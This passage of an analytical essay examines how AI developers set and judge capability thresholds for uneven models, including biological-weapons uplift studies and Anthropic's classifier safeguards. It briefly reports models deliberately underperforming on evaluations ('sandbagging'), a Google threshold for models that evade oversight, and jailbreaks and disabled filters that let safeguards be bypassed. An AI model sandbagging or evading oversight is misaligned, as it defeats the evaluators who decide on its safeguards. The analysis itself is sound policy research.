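A standard intelligence test avoids this mismatch because its norms all come from one population. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the Wechsler adult test to six models, all from around 2024. People average 100 on its scales, with a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning, which is mostly about shapes and pictures. The formula gives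 these scores a J of 2.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145, 145 and 81, for a J of 2.01. The difference between the two J values is almost entirely due to perceptual reasoning.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a harder test because so many results were at the top or bottom of the human scale. Its memory tasks use sequences of up to 1,600 items, compared with at most nine in the original, but Gemini 3.0 Flash still got every memory question right. The researchers also set the same kind of algebra puzzle in words and in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% of the verbal puzzles and 69% of the visual ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both. But Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 80% of the answers when asked what was missing from a picture. The gap between verbal and visual algebra had closed within a few releases while this other gap remained, and J would not distinguish between them.

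### Other profiles of ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already scored models on separate abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities, and they set that adult's level at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its performance, and recommend publishing the score for each ability because a total can hide a crippling weakness.

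They also describe how a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can keep a very long document in its working memory. They consider such workarounds brittle and inefficient. Even a brittle workaround matters for a safety assessment, though, if it lasts long enough for the model to finish a harmful project.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to the plain average and proposed a family of averages that runs from the plain average towards the minimum, penalising low scores increasingly heavily. GPT-5's score drops from 58% to 24% when averaged over part of that range. But the result depends heavily on the treatment of a zero score, which Fourati replaces with one millionth of full marks. With that replacement, GPT-5 gets 16% on the geometric mean, one member of the family. It would get about 39% if the zero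 were replaced with one hundredth of full marks.

Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single number with a profile of ten mental faculties. Morris is a co-author, and the follow-up cites the January paper. For each faculty, the profile would give the percentage of adults a system outperforms, based on a representative sample of those who have finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, whereas the January paper compares a bare model with unaided people. Testing the whole system suits safety assessments better, since tools can make up for a model's weaknesses. But percentiles cannot show how far a system is above the best person in the sample, and Burnell and colleagues stress that such profiles do not replace tests of complete tasks.

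*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each test question on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields and volume of work. The scales run from 0 to "5 or more" and do not depend on a human sample. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties from distorting the result, the researchers count only questions whose other demands are no higher than the level they are testing.

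Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks, then trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model answered correctly and one that it answered incorrectly, the program identified the correctly answered question about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On kinds of task that were not in its training data, it did so 81% of the time.

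This method is the closest fit for capability thresholds because it compares a model's abilities with the demands of a particular task. If a step requires level 4 in an ability and the model is at level 2, the model will probably fail, however strong its other abilities are. An evaluator could in principle rate each step of a harmful project this way. But the method has so far predicted only answers to test questions, not the outcome of long projects, and estimating an ability above level 5 requires extending a curve beyond the top of the rating scale.

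Even a detailed profile gives only one score for each ability, which can hide that a model handles one task and fails at a very similar one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents a model's knowledge as points scattered along a line, with the model guessing between them. A random question is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, so users see larger errors than the average gap would suggest. Larger models have more points and smaller gaps, but the gaps remain uneven.

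In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of unevenness with 50 computer-generated card games. They predicted each model's strength at a game from its results on the others, using five properties of the games, such as how much a move depends on what happens later. A model's "local jaggedness" is the prediction error that remains after correcting for chance. It was 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest player, and between 0.08 and 0.12 for the leading models of April 2026. At least among these card games, results on one task predicted results on similar tasks better for the leading models than for the weakest one. The estimates for three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, are less precise because each faced only one opponent in most games.

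## How developers turn many test scores into one verdict

A developer that has tested a model ends up with dozens of scores, but for each capability threshold in its policy it has to decide whether the model has reached it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a procedure for making this decision, but none of the procedures includes a formula for combining the scores.

### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

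OpenAI begins with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that it can run on every model its policy covers. Each test has an indicative threshold. OpenAI describes the tests as proxies because they approximate the ability named in the capability threshold without measuring it directly. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes this group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders.

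The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it hasn't. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attempt by specialists to misuse the model, or an evaluation by an outside organisation. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

The finding depends partly on the indicative thresholds and partly on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests were. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the policy allows the group to conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. But the policy does not specify what should happen if, for example, three out of ten tests cross their thresholds, which is the sort of result an uneven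 model tends to produce.

### Anthropic's move from fixed tests to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and fixed some of their details, such as the share of computing power to use for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case, an evidence-backed argument that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold.

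Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. Tests chosen in advance may miss new risks, or may be stricter than the danger warrants. The company's most accurate tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was impractical. Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods.

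The affirmative case also changed how developers handle unclear evidence. With fixed tests, a developer treats a model as below the threshold unless a test flags it. An affirmative case requires the developer to argue that the model is safely below the threshold even if no test has flagged it, so doubt counts against the model. In May 2025, this process led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2, though it described both in the same system card, the document that accompanies a release.

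Since February 2026, Anthropic has published its conclusions in Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months. Each one covers all the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones. As well as whether any of them has crossed a threshold, it discusses how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

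Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. So in a borderline case, if Anthropic concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, it also doesn't have to let outsiders check that conclusion. As a partial remedy, the policy has since April 2026 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, to request a review whatever Anthropic concludes.

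### Google's two kinds of level

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the first version of its policy, Google DeepMind (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached one of these levels. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These alerts can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores.

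An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. An alert therefore does not always lead to a finding that the model has reached the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document by the archive ConductAtlas.

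In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are "significant" but not "severe". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which they updated for the new version, explain that these levels are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level is a separate threshold with its own safeguards, whereas reaching an alert threshold is evidence that a model may be getting close to a critical level.

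| Level | What a model at this level does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (critical) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| The same weapons (tracked) | Helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None specified |
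| Cyberattack (critical) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research (critical) | Has already helped to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
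| Automation of AI research (critical) | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understands its own deployment and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None specified |

The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, in which higher levels protect a model's weights against more capable thieves. Google added level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

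Before releasing a model that has reached any level in the table, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable. A critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For the AI research and stealth levels, these checks also cover high-risk uses inside the company. Google may accept weaker security if comparable models from other developers are no better protected.

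Some of the wording is ambiguous when a model's capabilities are uneven. "Any team of researchers at Google" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model that can replace a team whose work is easy to check may be unable to replace other teams.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at GovAI welcomes the tracked levels but points out that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the policy does not distinguish in practice. The reviewer also finds the stealth level vague and asks which tests would decide whether a model has reached it. That complaint is fair, but the policy does specify that a model reaches the stealth level when Google *cannot rule out* the danger, so inconclusive evidence is enough to require safeguards.

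### Pooling ten tests

Whatever else goes into the judgment, someone has to decide how many alarms are enough. Suppose a developer has ten tests for one threshold. Each test gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless models and detects 80% of dangerous ones, and the tests are independent, so an error on one makes an error on another no more likely. (The numbers are invented.)

If one alarm is enough to trigger the safeguards, the developer misses almost no dangerous models, but it gets a false alarm for 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of the harmless ones. If all ten tests must give an alarm, there are almost no false alarms, but the developer catches only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the dangerous models.

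Requiring three alarms out of ten flags only 1.2% of harmless models. It also catches almost every dangerous model, provided that dangerous models are likely to do well on every test. But an uneven model might be dangerous because it is strong at the bottleneck, which two of the ten tests measure. If it has an 80% chance of setting off each of those two alarms and does no better than a harmless model on the other eight tests, the three-alarm rule catches it only 23% of the time.

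| Alarms needed | False alarm for a harmless model | Catches a dangerous model strong on all ten tests | Catches a dangerous model strong on two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | over 99.9% | 23% |
| 5 of 10 | under 0.01% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 10 of 10 | practically 0% | 11% | practically 0% |

A developer that knows which two tests measure the bottleneck can do much better with the same scores. If it flags a model whenever either of those tests raises an alarm, it catches the uneven model 96% of the time and wrongly flags about 10% of harmless models. If it picks the wrong two tests, it catches the uneven model only about 10% of the time. To choose how to pool the scores, a developer therefore needs a view of how the harmful project works and who would supply the missing skills.

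The one-alarm rule resembles the strongest-link reading of a threshold, and the ten-alarm rule resembles the weakest-link reading. But the ten-alarm rule is a poor choice even when the weakest-link reading is right for a threat. Because the tests make mistakes, a model with every necessary ability would set off all ten alarms only 11% of the time.

Real tests also overlap. Ten quizzes based on the same textbooks may all give the wrong result for the same model. If their results always match, they amount to one test, and every pooling rule gives 5% false alarms and 80% detection. A developer that uses the one-alarm rule without knowing how much its tests overlap could have a false-alarm rate between 5% and 40%.

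False alarms can lead to unnecessary safeguards that use a lot of computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Developers therefore have good reason to use automated tests only as a first stage. Suppose that any alarm leads to an expert study that clears 95% of harmless models and recognises 90% of dangerous ones, with errors unrelated to those of the tests. Only 2% of harmless models would then get unnecessary safeguards, and the developer would catch 88% of the uneven dangerous ones. This works only if a study follows every alarm, but OpenAI lets its advisory group decide whether to ask for one.

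### When the scores mislead

Unevenness also makes the tests less reliable, which the example leaves out by treating each test as equally reliable for every model. A model with a high score may still do poorly at the real task. For example, it may answer every troubleshooting question on a test but fail to notice that something has gone wrong halfway through a long project.

To show that a model has not crossed a threshold, a developer needs tests that are easier than the real task, because a model that fails the easier version should also fail the harder one. To show that a model has crossed it, the developer needs tests at least as hard as the real task. Both inferences depend on the same things being hard for the model and for the people who designed the tests. A model with uneven capabilities might fail a test that looks easy and still manage the real task, especially if it allows retries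 or outside help.

Low scores are also hard to interpret because a test may not draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further on the dangerous task. Even so, it treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to draw capabilities out.

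Google makes similar efforts, but for the AI research thresholds it can also use evidence of its own progress, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research. Outsiders may, however, work harder than its testers to get help with an attack.

Better elicitation doesn't raise all scores equally. Letting a model run its code and try again may greatly improve its programming but not its judgment about which experiment to run. A developer that doesn't allow this during testing may underestimate the model and misidentify its bottleneck. The model may also do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". If a model does this, OpenAI plans to use an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance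 in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

As models improve, tests saturate, meaning that models score close to the maximum. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that can just answer its hardest questions from one that is far more capable. It also can't help show that a model is below a threshold, since that depends on the model failing something. One saturated test is enough to trigger the one-alarm rule for every later model, and three are enough to trigger the three-alarm rule.

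Developers can respond to saturated tests by dropping them or raising their indicative thresholds. When models are uneven, dropping saturated tests leaves a set that mostly measures weaknesses, because tests saturate first where models are strongest. The average score then falls even though no model has become less capable. If the strength that saturated a test lies at the bottleneck, dropping that test removes the developer's most relevant evidence, so the developer should replace the test with a harder one.

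### Manipulation as a test case

Tests for harmful manipulation are less established than tests for biological or cyberattack risks, and developers disagree about whether it needs a threshold. OpenAI's first policy had one for persuasion, but version 2 dropped it. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The company tracks a capability only if it has a plausible route to harm, tests can closely measure its potential for that harm, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

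The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a need for action by society does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Requiring an ability to be measurable keeps the policy practical, but it could also leave out dangerous abilities that are hard to test, and a model's profile may be uneven in just those areas.

Google, by contrast, added its manipulation level in September 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the policy's four risk domains. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory and its testing methods as still developing. In the report on Gemini 4 Argon, the assessment against the manipulation level runs about eleven pages, compared with five for weapons and two for cyberattack. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that a verdict on manipulation needs a lot of explanation.

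The wording suggests why. To reach this level, a model must systematically and substantially change both beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts". On a strict reading, a model that changes what people say about an investment but not what they do with their money is below the level, because it has only one of the two required effects. The policy doesn't specify whether a model reaches the level if it has both effects in conversations about money but neither in conversations about health. One context would be enough for a fraudster who wants to steal savings, because the fraud doesn't require a model that is also persuasive about medicine.

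### Judgment or fixed rules

Critics of these procedures mostly accept that someone has to interpret the scores, but they object that the policies put few limits on how. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the High threshold for cyberattack vague and finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. It also points out that models might help human attackers a great deal before they can automate attacks, so a threshold that requires automation could miss an uneven but dangerous model.

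The GovAI reviewer similarly criticizes Google's policy for not specifying who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, and for leaving Google to decide when to involve outside experts.

Discretion also depends on the people who exercise it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders could not easily tell how much had changed, and they mostly cannot see the work of the staff the policy relies on.

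The developers reply that fixed rules would work worse. Anthropic's experience with its first policy supports this. The arithmetic above does too, because a rule that counts alarms can miss an uneven model that an expert would recognise as dangerous. Google writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Developers can also use judgment to be more cautious, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra before establishing that the model was at the Critical level.

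Developers are right that they need to be able to revise their tests, since no one could sensibly have kept the same tests since 2023. But the same freedom lets a company explain away an unwelcome result. Google may respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing but no longer automatically brings stricter safeguards, which Anthropic said the abilities it first had in mind did not warrant. Both practices may be reasonable, but an outsider who sees only the new threshold can't tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient result.

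A company can stay free to change its tests and still commit to what it will do when their results conflict. Anthropic did this with its affirmative case, which required evidence that a model was far from the threshold. Google does it with its stealth level, which counts a danger that the company cannot rule out. OpenAI's current policy has no such default for mixed results from its automated tests, although the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026 that it was working on a framework for structured safety arguments.

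## The biological weapons thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one covers people with little training who want to make a known weapon, while the higher one mostly covers weapons that nobody has made yet.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model must be able to do | What the developer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025 |
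| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Stand in for scarce experts, so that the team can complete the project | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, Critical (either row is enough) | An expert | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
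| | Nobody | Complete the full cycle of making a regulated or new biological threat, using tools and equipment | The same |

Despite their similarities, the two lower thresholds apply differently to an uneven model. Anthropic's includes deploying the weapon, so the novice has more steps to complete. But the model only has to "significantly help", which could mean a lot of help with one step or a little with each. OpenAI's requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help the novice would not otherwise have had, and this help must enable the novice to create the threat. If the novice still cannot complete one of the steps, the model has not met that requirement. OpenAI's wording therefore implies the weakest-link reading, applied to the steps a novice cannot do alone, while Anthropic's is compatible with either reading.

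OpenAI's Critical threshold joins both readings with "or". The strongest-link reading fits a model that helps an expert, and the weakest-link reading fits one that works without people. This works well for uneven models because each alternative makes clear who supplies the skills the model lacks.

The thresholds also need a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but its policy gives no baseline for known weapons. A fixed year matters because if developers compared each model only with the one before it, every release might add a little help and none would ever cross the threshold.

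Chemical weapons get less dedicated testing than biological weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar approach. Anthropic had no specialists try to misuse the model for chemical weapons, reasoning that the more capable Claude Mythos Preview had already been through such testing and that Opus 4.8 did not outperform it overall on the biological tests or on a test of organic chemistry. This assumes that skill in biology is a good guide to skill in chemistry, which is far from certain when models' capabilities are uneven.

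### Written tests and laboratory work

Models overtook human experts on written tests some time ago. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test consists of virology questions that include images. According to Anthropic, experts averaged 22.1% on it. Opus 4.8 scored 47% in May 2026, and Mythos Preview 57.4%.

Novices also do much better on such tests with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access scored 5.1% on the virology test, while those who could also use AI models scored 27.7%. That is above the expert average Anthropic gives, although the two figures may not come from exactly the same questions. Across all the study's tests, access to models multiplied novices' accuracy by about 3.5, from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, is higher because it is a ratio of odds.

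All of that work was done at a screen, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do in a real laboratory. The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

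The researchers assigned participants at random to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants received safety training, but no instruction in laboratory techniques and no procedure to follow. They had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

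The main measure was the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped most with a task that novices could often do anyway. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Assembling DNA was much harder for both groups, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for it. Participants with models requested materials earlier but were no more likely to request the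 right ones. As in the five-step example, help with a step that is not the bottleneck does little for the whole project.

The trial leaves open the possibility that models help novices. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models did better at 21 of them. Pooling the data from all five tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

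So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence against an enormous effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. If "significantly help" means doubling a novice's chances, the trial does not settle whether models do so.

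Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. These omissions matter more because the trial showed that models help more with some tasks than with others.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' strong test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Specialists write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also not have used the models effectively, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

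Developers run uplift trials too. In 2025, Anthropic ran one with Claude Opus 4 on acquiring biological weapons. A system card from February 2026 describes Anthropic's trials in creative biology and virology protocols. Hong and colleagues note that most public studies with human participants have tested planning on paper or finding information. The few hands-on studies before theirs, including one by Anthropic, had ten participants or fewer, covered only a short task, or both. A written plan can show that a model has filled a gap in someone's knowledge, but not that the person could carry out the plan.

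### The precaution of May 2025

Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4 before the Active Site trial began. Its policy at the time required it to show that a model had not passed the threshold. If it could not, Anthropic promised, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The lower weapons threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons until Anthropic removed them in 2026.

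Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 lists the evidence the company considered, including the acquisition trial, attempts by experts to misuse the model, long virology tasks and several tests of knowledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo (2025) of TIME that Opus 4 was more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so on 22 May it released Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections.

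These protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Approved users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and takes precautions against theft of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal the weights. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting unfiltered access, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft.

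The precaution lets Anthropic release a model without first settling whether the model has crossed the threshold, a question that matters less if the safeguards work. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic writes that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the corresponding protections are in place, because the question is then "less load-bearing".

The disadvantage is that the company also has less reason to find out. In one automated test of a single step, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, a generally stronger model, succeeded for none. Anthropic thinks the grading program wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It has put off improving its tests for known weapons because it already protects its leading public models by default, and it is working on tests for novel weapons instead.

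Anthropic remained unsure for more than a year. It wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5, released in mid-2026, as having the lower capability. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such weapons. Anthropic used the same cautious wording for Claude Opus 5 in July. It judged that the later Mythos 5.1 does have the capability and could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. If that judgment is right, the precaution gave Anthropic time to build and test its safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

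Legitimate biologists bear much of the burden of these safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, to switch users to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also serve weapons development. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had done little for safety.

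The benefit depends on the safeguards being switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models from the activation in May 2025 until April 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the about 50,000 people with access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts afterwards.

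Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in practice. Even so, it has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low. Its February report had not considered these platforms.

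This was a failure of the safeguards, not the threshold. Anthropic had made the cautious decision about Opus 4 but failed to apply it to thousands of users for eleven months. A developer that relies on safeguards because it cannot measure a capability needs to check those safeguards as carefully as it would have checked the capability.

### The rewritten threshold for novel weapons

The higher threshold has changed more than the lower one. Anthropic has worded it in three main ways since 2025.

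| Version of the policy | Who uses the model | What the model must be able to do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons, for example through new designs or faster work | Not specified |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significantly help them create or obtain and deploy a weapon | Far beyond COVID-19 |
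| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Functionally substitute for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier, so that the team can complete the project | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, any kind of significant help counted toward the threshold. In version 3.3, Anthropic identifies one bottleneck, the shortage of world-leading specialists, and supposes that there are perhaps hundreds of them. So far, this is a strongest-link threshold.

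The next sentence of the policy begins with "That is" and adds a second test. With the model, a team that would otherwise have had to recruit a specialist must be able to complete the whole project. This is a weakest-link condition on the team and the model together, because the test is not met if there is even one step that neither can do.

Anthropic presents the two sentences as equivalent, but they can give different results. Suppose a model designs agents as well as a leading specialist, but neither it nor the team knows how to spread them. The model has replaced the scarce expert, yet the team cannot finish. Now suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has four steps and the team has a 60% chance of completing each, so it succeeds 13% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 75%, the team succeeds 32% of the time. The model has more than doubled the team's chance of success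 without coming close to a world-leading specialist at any step. Version 3.0 would probably have counted that as significant help. Version 3.3 would count it only if the assessors decided that many small improvements add up to a substitute for an expert.

A third case is a team that already employs a specialist and uses the model to work faster. Version 2.2 explicitly mentioned acceleration, while version 3.3 concerns teams that would otherwise have to recruit one. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says it is uncertain how much models could speed up weapons development by people who already have expertise. That uncertainty no longer bears directly on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

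Anthropic announced the change as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in the Opus 4.8 card, it called the new wording a clarification. It said its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the threshold would work under either version.

Mowshowitz rejected that description in *Claude Opus 4.8*, saying that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to pass and that the change weakens the policy. Mowshowitz argued that the lack of a top virologist is only one of many barriers that together protect the public, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. Mowshowitz also doubted that a model must support the whole project to be dangerous. A later commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, repeated the objection that the new wording excludes other routes to a novel weapon.

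Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic raised the level of ability required, but "strictly harder" is not quite right, because the rewrite also lowered the scale of harm. The old threshold required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, so a model that replaced a leading specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would meet only the new one. The higher ability requirement soon mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model was below the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to The Next Web, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly concluded that the company's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

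Those statements are very close to the wording of version 3.0. Mythos 5 still might not have crossed the old threshold, since Anthropic may have meant weapons less destructive than that threshold required. But unless the company explains which kind of harm it meant, it can hardly keep relying on the argument that both versions lead to the same conclusion.

Crossing the threshold would also have smaller consequences than it once did. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need a stricter level of safeguards, Level 4. It now plans to extend protections at least as strong as Level 3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers about them. It still recommends much stronger security for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting it alone. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to halt development at its Critical level until it had specified adequate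 safeguards. A company has more reason to argue that its model is below a threshold if crossing it would halt development than if it would only add modest work.

### Which skill is scarce

Whether a model removes the bottleneck depends on which skill is scarce. One view is that the scarcity of practical laboratory skill still protects the public, because people learn it by doing and a model can only describe it. The Active Site trial is the best evidence for this view, since models that do very well on written tests did not help more novices complete the core tasks.

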